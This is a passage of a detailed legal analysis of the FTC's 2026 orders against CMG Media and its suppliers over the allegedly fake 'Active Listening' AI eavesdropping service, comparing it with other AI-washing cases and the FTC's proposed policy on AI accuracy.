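But Facebook could show the court a policy that described what it was doing. The sellers pointed only to microphone access, and the FTC quotes no passage in which they named an app whose terms disclosed recording household conversations for ads. Such disclosure matters because courts ask what a reasonable user would have understood from the terms. In 2013, a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit over Google's scanning of Gmail messages because someone who read Google's policies would not necessarily have understood that it was intercepting emails to target ads. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), an appeals court revived a lawsuit over Chrome browser data because the lower court had not considered how an ordinary user would read Google's disclosures.

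A clear clause would not necessarily have satisfied the FTC either. In 2009, the agency charged Sears with deception over software that tracked nearly everything its users did online. Users had accepted a long licence agreement that described the tracking, but the FTC alleged that the disclosure was not prominent enough. Sears settled, so no court ruled on that theory. A company that disclosed its eavesdropping on page 30 of an app's terms might therefore defeat Dana's lawsuit and still face an FTC case. It would have no agreement with Luis or Priya unless they had also installed the app.

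## The orders: payments, prohibitions and twenty years of oversight

The orders do not require anyone to obtain consent before recording a conversation. They forbid the three companies to make false statements about advertising services, including false statements about consent. Under the FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation, Decision and Order*, CMG must not misrepresent any of the following, "expressly or by implication":

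1. any quality or feature of the advertising and marketing services it sells
2. any collection or use of voice data
3. whether people have agreed to let a company collect, use or disclose their voice data
4. how well its services can target ads at a particular area

The bans on false statements about voice data, consent and location correspond to the three claims that the FTC challenged. The ban on misdescribing any quality or feature is much broader. It would cover an inflated click rate or an invented number of data sources, even for a service unrelated to microphones. CMG must therefore also describe its current AIM Data product accurately, although the FTC has made no allegation about it.

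The suppliers' orders contain the same four bans, but the wording differs slightly. CMG's order covers services offered by CMG or by a business it controls. PPC Land concluded that this makes it wider than the other two, because it reaches CMG's subsidiaries. But CMG's order is narrower in another respect, because the FTC's *In the Matter of MindSift LLC, Decision and Order* covers statements made in connection with advertising or marketing services, whoever offers them. MindSift, which was accused of writing someone else's sales pitch, could therefore break its order by writing a false script about voice data for another broadcaster to use.

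The MindSift order also binds the company's successors, and its officers and employees if they know about the order. But the FTC did not make any of the founders an individual party. If they closed MindSift and started a new firm, the agency would have to show that the new firm was a successor or was acting together with the old one.

### Where the $930,000 goes

CMG must pay $880,000 and each supplier $25,000 within eight days of the FTC publishing the final orders on its website. The agency announced the orders on 27 August 2026, so the deadline is about 4 September. PPC Land called the timetable unusually short, but the companies could easily meet it because their lawyers already held the money in escrow.

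The FTC can put the money into a fund for refunds and the cost of sending them. Each company must provide enough customer information for the agency to reach "all purchasers" of the service, and answer further requests within 14 days. If the FTC decides some refunds are impractical, or if money is left over, it can spend the rest on related measures such as consumer information. Anything it doesn't use goes to the US Treasury, and the companies have no right to object.

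It is not entirely clear who will get a refund. The FTC said in May that all three payments would go to CMG's customers, but MindSift and 1010 Digital Works allegedly also sold the service directly to small businesses. Those businesses appear to be among the "purchasers" in the suppliers' orders.

The FTC also hasn't explained why CMG pays about 95% of the total even though the suppliers faced an additional legal charge. A likely reason is that CMG, with its television and radio stations, had most of the customers. It is less likely that the suppliers couldn't afford more, because when the FTC accepts less for that reason, its order usually refers to sworn financial statements, and the MindSift order mentions none.

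The orders also make it harder for the companies to avoid paying by going bankrupt. A bankrupt company can escape many of its debts, but American law makes an exception for some debts that arise from fraud. Normally the FTC would have to prove the fraud. Here, the companies agreed that a court will treat the facts in the complaint as true if the FTC has to sue for its money. They otherwise refused to admit anything, and this exception applies only to cases brought by the FTC or on its behalf to collect the payment, so a roofer who sued CMG for a bigger refund could not rely on it. The clause will probably never matter, because the full amount is in escrow.

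### Why the payment is redress and not a fine

The $930,000 the FTC obtained is redress, which is money for the customers who were misled. Bloomberg Law used "fines" in a headline about the FTC's action against CMG, and Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates (August 17-21, 24-28)* (2026) called the money "penalties". Both terms are misleading because a fine punishes a company and the government keeps the money. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5.

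The difference affects how to judge the amount, because a fine can be many times what a company earned from its conduct, whereas redress is meant to make up for customers' losses. If CMG took in more than $880,000 from Active Listening, it may have made a profit overall, before counting its legal fees and the loss of its status as a Google partner. CMG has not published its revenue from the service, so nobody outside the case can tell.

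Even redress is hard for the FTC to get without a company's agreement. For decades the agency sued companies under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets a federal court order a company to stop a practice, and judges often ordered refunds as well. The Supreme Court ended those refunds in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case in which a lower court had ordered a payday-lending business to pay $1.27 billion. Freeman and Bowling (2026) summarise the ruling in *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* as holding that Section 13(b) does not authorise restitution or similar payments.

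The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19, but the process is slow. It must first win an order in its own administrative proceedings and defend that order against any appeal before it can file a separate lawsuit for refunds. It must also start the administrative case within three years of the conduct. CMG began offering Active Listening in 2023, so by May 2026 the deadline for the earliest sales was near.

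The administrative stage has also become riskier for the agency. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out an order the FTC had issued against the software company Intuit after in-house proceedings over deceptive advertising. A company can appeal in any circuit where it does business, so others may try to bring their appeals there. According to PPC Land, the ruling probably doesn't threaten negotiated settlements. This seems right, because companies that settle give up their right to appeal.

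A settlement avoids this process because a company can agree to pay an amount that no court has ordered. Freeman and Bowling describe two recent examples. In 2025 accessiBe, which sells a tool for making websites accessible to disabled people, agreed to pay $1 million. The antivirus company Avast settled for $16.5 million in 2024 over the sale of its users' browsing data. The FTC returned $15.3 million of that to 103,152 people, or about $148 each. CMG's customers are businesses that may have paid thousands of dollars, so its refunds would probably be larger and go to far fewer recipients.

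Settling spared CMG years of litigation, during which more of its sales material would probably have become public. The company also did not have to admit anything.

### Twenty years of records

The remaining obligations will last until at least 26 August 2046. If the government sues one of the companies for violating its order, a new 20-year term starts from the date of the lawsuit, unless the company wins or the court dismisses the case.

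Each company has to file only one full report with the FTC without being asked, a year after the orders. In it, the company must explain under oath how it is complying and list all its businesses. After that, it must report certain changes, such as a merger or a bankruptcy filing, within 14 days. If the FTC asks in writing for another report or for records, the company has 10 days to respond.

Each company must also give a copy of its order to its directors, its officers and the managers responsible for the relevant work, and get a signed receipt from each. New managers must receive a copy before they start. At CMG, the recipients should include whoever coaches salespeople on how to answer sceptical customers. 1010 Digital Works has a single owner, so its task is much smaller.

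Most of the daily work of complying with the orders is keeping records. For 20 years, the companies must create records of their revenue and costs, the people who work on anything the orders cover, customer complaints and refund requests, and each different advertisement making a claim the orders cover. They must keep each record for five years. They must also keep any evidence that supports or contradicts their claims.

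Suppose CMG advertises that a list covers people within 10 miles of Orlando, and an employee's test shows that 40% of them live farther away. CMG must keep the results for five years after it last makes the claim, and the FTC can demand a copy. The FTC can also send an investigator who pretends to own a roofing firm, asks for a sales presentation and saves the slides.

The orders require the companies to keep whatever evidence they relied on for their claims, but no provision expressly requires them to have evidence before making a claim. PPC Land therefore overstated the orders slightly when it wrote that they create an "affirmative duty to substantiate" claims about voice data, consent and location. Other FTC orders do require evidence in advance. Freeman and Bowling note that Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, may not advertise the tool's accuracy without sufficient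 evidence. In practice the difference may be small, since a company that makes a claim without evidence takes a considerable risk that the claim is false.

### What a violation would cost

If a company breaks its order, the FTC can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The agency normally raises this maximum each year for inflation but left it unchanged in 2026 because the government lacked the necessary inflation data, according to PolicyRisk's *Digital Firm Settles FTC Unfair Practices Claims* (2026).

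| Company | Settlement payment | Violations needed to exceed it, at the maximum | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMG | $880,000 | 17 | $902,496 |
| MindSift | $25,000 | 1 | $53,088 |
| 1010 Digital Works | $25,000 | 1 | $53,088 |
| All three together | $930,000 | 18 | $955,584 |

CMG could quickly reach 18 violations if a court counted each false presentation separately. A salesperson who sent the same misleading slides to 40 roofing firms could expose the company to penalties of up to $2.1 million. CMG would presumably argue that sending the same slides 40 times was a single violation.

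Courts have accepted the stricter way of counting. *Reader's Digest* broke an FTC order by mailing imitation cheques, and in 1981 a federal appeals court treated each of the nearly 18 million mailings as a separate violation. But the penalty was only $1.75 million, or about 10 cents per mailing. The $53,088 is a maximum, and a judge who finds thousands of violations is likely to impose far less for each one.

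Penalties are still a greater threat to the suppliers, relative to what they have paid. A single violation could cost MindSift more than twice its settlement payment.

### What the companies may still sell

The orders do not ban email lists. In its complaint against CMG, the FTC called buying them "an industry practice" and did not suggest that the practice itself was illegal. CMG could tell an Orlando roofer that it was selling the email addresses of 2,000 people a data broker believed were interested in home improvement, and that about 200 of them lived within 10 miles. It could charge a large markup and withhold the broker's name, as long as it didn't mislead the roofer. The people on the list would have no more say over the sale than before.

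The orders also do not prohibit collecting voice data. A company that started recording people at home and described the service accurately to its customers would not violate any of the four bans, though it might break other laws, including the Wiretap Act. The orders do not require the companies to delete any data, either.

CMG's order doesn't require the company to tell former customers that, as the FTC alleges, the service used no voice data, so some may find out only if they receive a refund.

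### The objection from the Center for AI and Digital Policy

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, thought that the proposed orders against MindSift and 1010 Digital Works left out too much. In its reply of 26 August, the FTC (2026) summarised the Center's five requests:

1. a ban on monitoring and surveillance products
2. a broader definition of voice data
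3. a requirement to obtain people's affirmative consent, delete data and stop transferring it
4. the deletion of algorithms, which the FTC calls "algorithmic disgorgement"
5. governance programmes inside the companies

Deleting algorithms is meant to stop a company from profiting from data it should never have had. If a company trained an ad-targeting model on illegal recordings and deleted only the recordings, it could still profit from the model.

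The Center mainly warned that the orders seemed to allow eavesdropping if a company advertised it accurately. It also called the suppliers' business "digital eavesdropping" and mentioned the collection of biometric information, meaning data about people's bodies or voices.

The FTC replied that, according to its complaints, none of this had happened. It acknowledged that it had required consent and deletion in other cases, citing Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, and SpyFone, which sold software for secretly monitoring other people's phones. But it wrote that in those cases it had alleged that the companies collected personal information secretly or illegally. It concluded that the orders were "appropriately tailored" to the false claims and issued them unchanged.

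The FTC can impose stricter orders than this, as it did with SpyFone. According to Mondaq's *FTC Updates (December 8-12, 2025)* (2025), that order banned the company and Scott Zuckerman, who ran it, from selling or promoting any surveillance app or service. In 2025, Zuckerman asked the FTC to reopen the order, arguing that it burdened his new businesses, but the agency refused.

The commission has also continued to impose strict privacy terms under its current leadership. In January 2026 it finalised an order against General Motors, which had allegedly sold data on where and how millions of people drove. Freeman and Bowling write that the company must get drivers' affirmative express consent before collecting or sharing such data, and may not share data with consumer reporting agencies for five years. The order's differences from the Active Listening orders are consistent with the FTC's explanation,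 since General Motors allegedly had real data to misuse.

Some of the Center's requests fit the facts poorly. It asked for the deletion of recordings and of any algorithm trained on them, but if the FTC is right, the suppliers had neither. The Center took the sales pitch as an accurate account of the service, the same mistake many critics made in 2023.

A ban on surveillance products is harder to dismiss. The Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Ruberoid* (1952) that an FTC order can go beyond the exact conduct alleged and close off other likely routes to the same illegal goal. The FTC did something similar here when it banned false statements about *any* feature of the companies' services. The Center could argue that a company willing to sell overheard conversations it doesn't have might also sell real ones if it could get them.

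The FTC could answer that lying about surveillance and carrying it out are different violations, and that a court might not consider a ban on one reasonably related to the other. The agency also needed the companies to agree to the settlement. If it had insisted on tougher terms, they might have refused, and it would then have had to go through lengthy litigation to get refunds.

The FTC has the stronger argument on the Center's main warning. An order that forbids lying about a product doesn't make the product legal, just as an order against false mileage claims doesn't make it legal to sell a car without brakes.

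The omission has a practical consequence that the FTC's reply doesn't address. If MindSift launched a service next year that really recorded people at home, and told its customers so, it would not be violating its order. The FTC would have to begin a new case and prove that the recording was unfair, and it could not seek penalties under Section 5 for a first violation of that kind. If the order had included the ban that the Center wanted, MindSift could face a penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation, including the first.

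### A device that sends only keywords

The FTC did not separately answer the Center's request for a broader definition of voice data. The orders define the term as any full or partial audio file of a person's voice or audio communications, along with any transcript of such a file. PPC Land praised the orders for including transcripts, because a company could otherwise turn speech into text and say that it held no audio.

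But a listening device need not produce either. It could check speech for a few hundred words, as a smart speaker checks for its wake word, and discard the audio immediately. When someone said "mortgage", it would send a short message with the owner's email address and a number representing an interest in home loans.

| What the device sends | Is it voice data under the orders? |
|---|---|
| A recording of the whole conversation | Yes |
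| Two seconds of sound containing the word "mortgage" | Yes, as a partial audio file |
| A transcript of a saved recording | Yes |
| The word "mortgage", recognised without saving any sound | Doubtful |
| The number 17, standing for an interest in mortgages | Probably not |
| A voiceprint, meaning measurements that identify a speaker | Probably not |

The doubtful case depends on the words "such audio file". If the device never saved an audio file, the word it sent is arguably not a transcript of one. The FTC could reply that sound held in a device's memory for a second is a partial audio file, but the number 17 would still barely resemble a transcript.

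This gap is awkward because CMG's sales script described something close to the device in the example. In the script, a microphone picks up a keyword and an algorithm adds the speaker to a list. That could happen without anyone receiving a recording, so a service that worked exactly as CMG described might have collected no voice data as the orders define it.

The FTC could also rely on its complaint to interpret the order. *In the Matter of 1010 Digital Works LLC, Agreement Containing Consent Order* allows a court to use the complaint this way, and the CMG and MindSift agreements follow the same model. In the CMG complaint, the agency treats the remark about keywords as part of a claim to use voice data. That suggests a broad meaning, but a judge might hesitate to impose penalties based on a reading that the written definition doesn't clearly support.

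The gap makes little difference for most false statements. If 1010 Digital Works sold lists based on detected keywords but told customers that its service did not listen to anyone, it would be misdescribing a feature of its service, which would break the order whether or not the keywords counted as voice data. It would also break the order if it invented the keywords and sold another batch of email lists.

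The definition would have mattered much more if the FTC had also required consent before collecting voice data, as the Center asked. A company could then have avoided the requirement by sending the number 17 instead of a recording, so the definition would also have needed to cover information derived from speech.

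## Is this a case about AI?

The FTC (2026) announced the final orders under a headline that called Active Listening an "AI-Powered" marketing service, and it filed the announcement under artificial intelligence. Falsely claiming that a product uses AI, or overstating what its AI does, is known as AI washing. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts this as the agency's thirteenth such case since 2024. But neither the charge against CMG nor the four bans in its order mention AI.

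### Three ways to mislead people about AI

A company can advertise AI that it doesn't have. For example, a firm might sell a chatbot that answers customers' questions at night but actually pay people abroad to type the replies. A company can also exaggerate how well its real AI works. Or the AI may work well but serve a purpose that the company hides. A chatbot asked for the cheapest mortgage might name a lender that pays the chatbot's maker. Calling this last case AI washing stretches the term, since nobody has exaggerated what the AI can do, but the customer still isn't getting what they expected.

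The three differ in what the FTC has to prove. If there is no AI, the agency only needs to show how the product worked. If the AI is worse than advertised, somebody has to test it. A hidden purpose is the hardest to prove, because the FTC must find out what the developer built the system to do and what customers thought it was doing.

The AI that CMG advertised as Active Listening didn't exist, though other AI may have been involved in the service. In its complaint, the FTC denies that CMG used "AI to detect pertinent conversations", but it doesn't deny that AI was used elsewhere in the process. A data broker may well use machine learning to guess who is interested in home improvement, and Google and Facebook use it to decide who sees an ad. Zweifel-Keegan went a little further, writing that the service was not AI at all. He called this a "Wizard of Oz problem", with people buying email lists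 behind the curtain. The comparison is fair when applied to what customers thought they were paying for.

### In the pitch but not in the charge

The FTC's denial about AI is in the factual section of the CMG complaint. The formal count of what the company did wrong lists only the claims about voice data, consent and location. The FTC doesn't explain the omission. It may have wanted to avoid an argument about what counts as AI, since CMG could have pointed to a broker's software or Facebook's. It also didn't need the extra claim, because a service without voice data can't have used AI to analyse it.

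One reading of the omission is that this was ordinary false advertising in fashionable language. If CMG had written "our software" wherever it wrote "AI", the FTC could have brought the same count. Suppose instead that the recordings had been real and everyone had consented, but CMG had used paid listeners rather than AI. The count about voice data would have failed, even though the claim about AI was false. The FTC would have needed a new charge, and it might have struggled to show that a roofer who got good leads cared how CMG had found them.

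But the claim about AI probably helped persuade customers. CMG told businesses that its ability to identify buyers from casual conversations "may seem like black magic, but it's not-it's AI". A sceptical customer would want to know how anyone could sift through that much talk. If half a million people in a territory each talked near a device for two hours a day, CMG would need 125,000 employees working eight-hour shifts to hear it all, which no customer would believe. Crediting AI made the same claim believable without further explanation. The timing also helped, because CMG was selling the service about a year after ChatGPT came out, when many business owners had just watched software do things they had thought impossible.

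No customer has said publicly why they bought the service, so it is hard to know how much the word "AI" mattered. The brand name and the most striking headlines were about listening, and AI was mainly used to explain how that listening could work. The FTC's choice of charges therefore seems right, but a history of the sales pitch that left out AI would omit part of why it worked.

Zweifel-Keegan also sees harm to people who never bought the service. Passing off simpler processes as AI makes AI seem to be everywhere, which makes it harder to decide which systems need special rules. For example, Senator Blackburn and many others spent months asking how to control Active Listening as a listening technology, when according to the FTC it was a list of email addresses.

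### How the case compares with others

The FTC's other cases mostly involve products that existed but did less than the seller claimed. The table compares Active Listening with four of them. The FTC's account of each case consists of allegations, which the companies settled.

| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Money to be paid | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMG and its two suppliers | AI finds buyers in overheard conversations | The service consisted of email lists | $930,000 | No false statements about advertising services, voice data, consent or location |
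| DoNotPay | A "robot lawyer" can replace a human one | The company never tested it against a lawyer's work | $193,000 | Evidence required before comparing a service to a professional; notice to past subscribers |
| accessiBe | An AI tool can make any website meet accessibility standards | The tool did not do this for all websites | $1 million | Evidence required before claiming that a tool ensures compliance |
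| Workado | A detector identifies AI-written text with 98% accuracy | It was right 53% of the time on general text | None | Evidence required before making accuracy claims; notice to customers |
| Air AI | "Conversational AI" can replace customer service staff, and buyers will make money | Buyers did not earn the promised profits | $50,000 of an $18 million judgment | Ban on selling business opportunities |

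Like Rytr, DoNotPay was part of Operation AI Comply in 2024. According to the FTC, the company hired no lawyers to check the quality of its service's legal features. This failing differs from CMG's because the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had no evidence for its main claim, which left open the possibility that the service was sometimes as good as a lawyer. The FTC also called some of DoNotPay's other claims false or misleading. One of these, according to the FTC's replies to public comments on the settlement, was that it could check a small business's website for violations of federal and state law using only an email address.

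Workado is the clearest example of a company that sold real AI but overstated its performance. The FTC alleged that it had trained or adjusted its model to work well only on academic writing, while telling customers that it had also used blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The model would misjudge whether AI wrote a blog post about 17 times in 1,000 at the advertised accuracy of 98.3%. At the 53.2% the FTC alleged, it would make 468 mistakes, compared with about 500 from flipping a coin.

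The agency's accounts differ on whether that test was independent or internal. Its press release attributes the low figure to "independent testing", but Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, calls it internal testing, which would suggest that the company knew about the figure. Workado paid nothing. The terms listed in Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC’s AI Crackdown Continues* include evidence for future claims, a notice to customers and compliance reports, but no refunds.

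The Air AI case resembles CMG's in one respect: the company called its main product "conversational AI", but the FTC charged it mostly over promises about earnings and refunds. Much of the same case could have been brought against a company that sold vending machines and used no AI. Customers lost roughly $19 million, according to the finance news site CFO Dive, and the FTC accepted $50,000 because the company and its owners could not pay more. If the agency divided that in proportion to losses, a customer who had lost $10,000 would get about $26.

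CMG's customers are likely to do much better, and the case against CMG was also easier to prove. DLA Piper notes that in several recent AI-washing cases, the companies lacked evidence for their claims, while the FTC accused CMG of making false ones. Active Listening allegedly detected no conversations at all, so nobody had to measure its accuracy.

The FTC's orders do sometimes mention AI. Growth Cave sold courses on running an online education business and claimed that its "AI software" would automate nearly all the work. The FTC alleged that users still had to upload their own advertisements, set appointments and write the messages the software sent. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) explains that the proposed orders forbid the defendants from misrepresenting that a product will use AI to increase profits or efficiency. The FTC had used nearly the same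 words in three earlier cases about business opportunities.

CMG's order contains no such clause, but its ban on misdescribing any feature of CMG's advertising services covers false claims about AI in those services. If CMG started selling something else, such as an AI accounting program, it could falsely advertise that product without violating the order, though the FTC could bring a new case.

Seven of the last eight AI-washing cases in DLA Piper's count involved claims made to other businesses. One reason may be that sellers of AI tools tend to promise savings or extra income, which appeal most to people running a small firm. These customers also have nobody on staff who could test the claims. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors, has brought similar cases, including one in 2025 against the restaurant technology company Presto Automation, according to CFO Dive.

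### Police the claims, leave the technology alone

The FTC under Ferguson has kept bringing cases over false claims about AI while opposing most new restrictions on AI itself. Mufarrige, who runs the consumer protection bureau, argued in his March 2026 speech that these positions support each other because people won't widely adopt a new product if they can't trust what sellers say about it. A roofer who wasted $3,000 on Active Listening may well refuse to buy a scheduling tool whose maker truthfully says it uses AI.

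Ferguson made a similar argument to Congress in April 2026. DLA Piper quotes him as saying that the agency encourages growth by "targeting bad actors who undermine innovation through deception". The FTC told senators in its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that its focus was vigorous enforcement of existing law. Mufarrige called himself "no friend to sweeping, economy-wide rules", though he supports narrow ones where there is good evidence of a problem.

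The decision to cancel Rytr's order is part of the same policy, as is a study of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. For the study, the FTC demanded information from seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta. Mufarrige presented the study as a way to learn about the risks without holding back innovation.

The Active Listening case suited this approach well because the FTC could act against a false claim about AI without telling any AI developer how to build its product. The case was also consistent with the previous commission's position. All five commissioners voted for the final order against DoNotPay in January 2025, before Ferguson became chairman, and neither side in the Rytr dispute argued that companies should be free to lie about what their AI does.

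### The proposed statement on accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC went beyond claims about what AI can do and proposed how it would apply its ban on deception to AI systems with hidden aims. In the proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC argued that AI companies lead customers to expect objective and accurate answers, so a company that secretly distorts its system's answers for ideological reasons could be deceiving them. Both commissioners voted to seek comments, which were due by 31 July.

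According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the proposal concerns companies that steer their systems toward undisclosed objectives. It treats mistakes that come from the limits of the technology separately, so not every wrong answer counts as deception. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* notes that the agency's earlier work on AI had mostly concerned false claims about capabilities, as the Active Listening case does.

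The statement also targets state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to explain how Section 5 would override state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models", according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). His order singled out Colorado's AI law, which the state has since revised. The FTC wrote that the law appeared to force companies to change their systems' answers to suit the state's ideology, and that federal law overrides such a requirement where the two conflict.

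Critics attacked both parts. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, objects that the FTC inferred a promise of objectivity from slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", which the agency would normally dismiss as puffery. He also finds the proposal one-sided because its examples of hidden aims include "equity" and left-wing ideology, while a footnote exempts some refusals to answer and limits imposed for cybersecurity. An undisclosed safety rule that blocks a request also steers the user away from what they wanted, so he thinks the FTC needs evidence of what users expect in both cases.

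Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object to the proposal mainly on free speech grounds in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). They compare it to a rule requiring newspapers that put ideology ahead of accuracy to change their editing or print a disclaimer. They also argue that a language model has no neutral state to return to, because developers have to make choices at every stage of training. The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. In *FTC Should Protect Consumers. Not Shield AI Companies from State Oversight*, the Open Markets Institute accuses the agency of inventing a conflict with state law.

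The FTC has a reasonable point about hidden aims. It cites a figure that more than 90% of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them, so a company could influence a great many decisions before anyone noticed. Sayyed replies that this shows people rely on the answers, not that they expect a system with only one objective. The FTC's argument about state laws is weaker, because it accepts that a prominent disclosure can change what users expect. A company could therefore follow Colorado's law without deceiving its users if it prominently told them it was doing so.

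These critics don't object to cases like the one against CMG. Sayyed accepts the actions against DoNotPay, Workado and Evolv, which sells weapons scanners, as ordinary deception cases about claims that someone could prove false. Public Knowledge and its co-authors say that the FTC keeps "ample authority" over AI companies' marketing, and the Open Markets Institute wants the agency to spend more of its effort on deceptive claims. The question of whether Active Listening used voice data has a yes or no answer, but there is no similar question to ask about a chatbot's advice on a marriage. BCLP's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the proposal doesn't connect traditional cases over what software can do with its theory about ideology.

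In the autumn of 2026 the FTC began to use its consumer protection powers on the largest AI developers. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 30 September that the agency would investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, one day after technology leaders signed an accord on self-regulation at the White House. The FTC then sent both companies subpoenas over safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). These are demands for evidence, not charges. They also concern possible harm from powerful systems that exist, whereas CMG's customers paid for a system that allegedly did not exist.

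### Does a settlement like this deter anyone?

The FTC's argument for bringing such cases depends on other sellers noticing them. Some probably do, since law firms send their clients alerts about each settlement. DLA Piper used this one to encourage companies marketing AI products to restrain their claims. A broadcaster with a legal department is likely to get that advice. It would also worry about bad publicity and 20 years of record-keeping, which may bother a large company more than paying $880,000.

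The deterrent is weaker for a seller who calculates the odds. Suppose a company can make $1 million from a false claim about AI, with a one in five chance that the FTC catches it and takes back the full amount. On average it would keep $800,000. The agency would have to take $5 million from each company it caught to remove the incentive, but redress only returns what customers lost. Legal fees and lost business make the false claim less profitable, though probably not by enough to deter a small firm that can close and start again under another name.

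Delay makes this worse. CMG settled almost two years after it allegedly stopped making the claims, so the FTC does not appear to have ended the sales of Active Listening. A seller who expects a product to last 18 months may not care much about an order that comes after the product is gone.

Experience since 2024 doesn't settle the argument. In December 2025, more than a year after Operation AI Comply, Ferguson said that AI companies' claims were "not infrequently" found to be "wildly inaccurate", according to DLA Piper. That suggests the earlier cases had not deterred everyone, but there might have been more false claims without them. The number of FTC cases can't settle the question either, since it rises both when more companies lie and when the agency works harder. Active Listening isn't evidence of whether the 2024 cases worked, because CMG had stopped selling it before the FTC announced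 them.

The FTC has asked Congress to restore the power it lost in the *AMG* decision to get refunds directly from a federal court. This would make refunds faster and give companies less reason to hold out for a cheap settlement. But it would still mainly recover customers' money and sellers' profits, so a company that expected to be caught only one time in five could still expect to profit. Action against individuals may deter more. The FTC sued Air AI's three owners along with their companies, and the proposed order bans the owners from selling business opportunities, even if they close the companies. MindSift's founders face no such ban.
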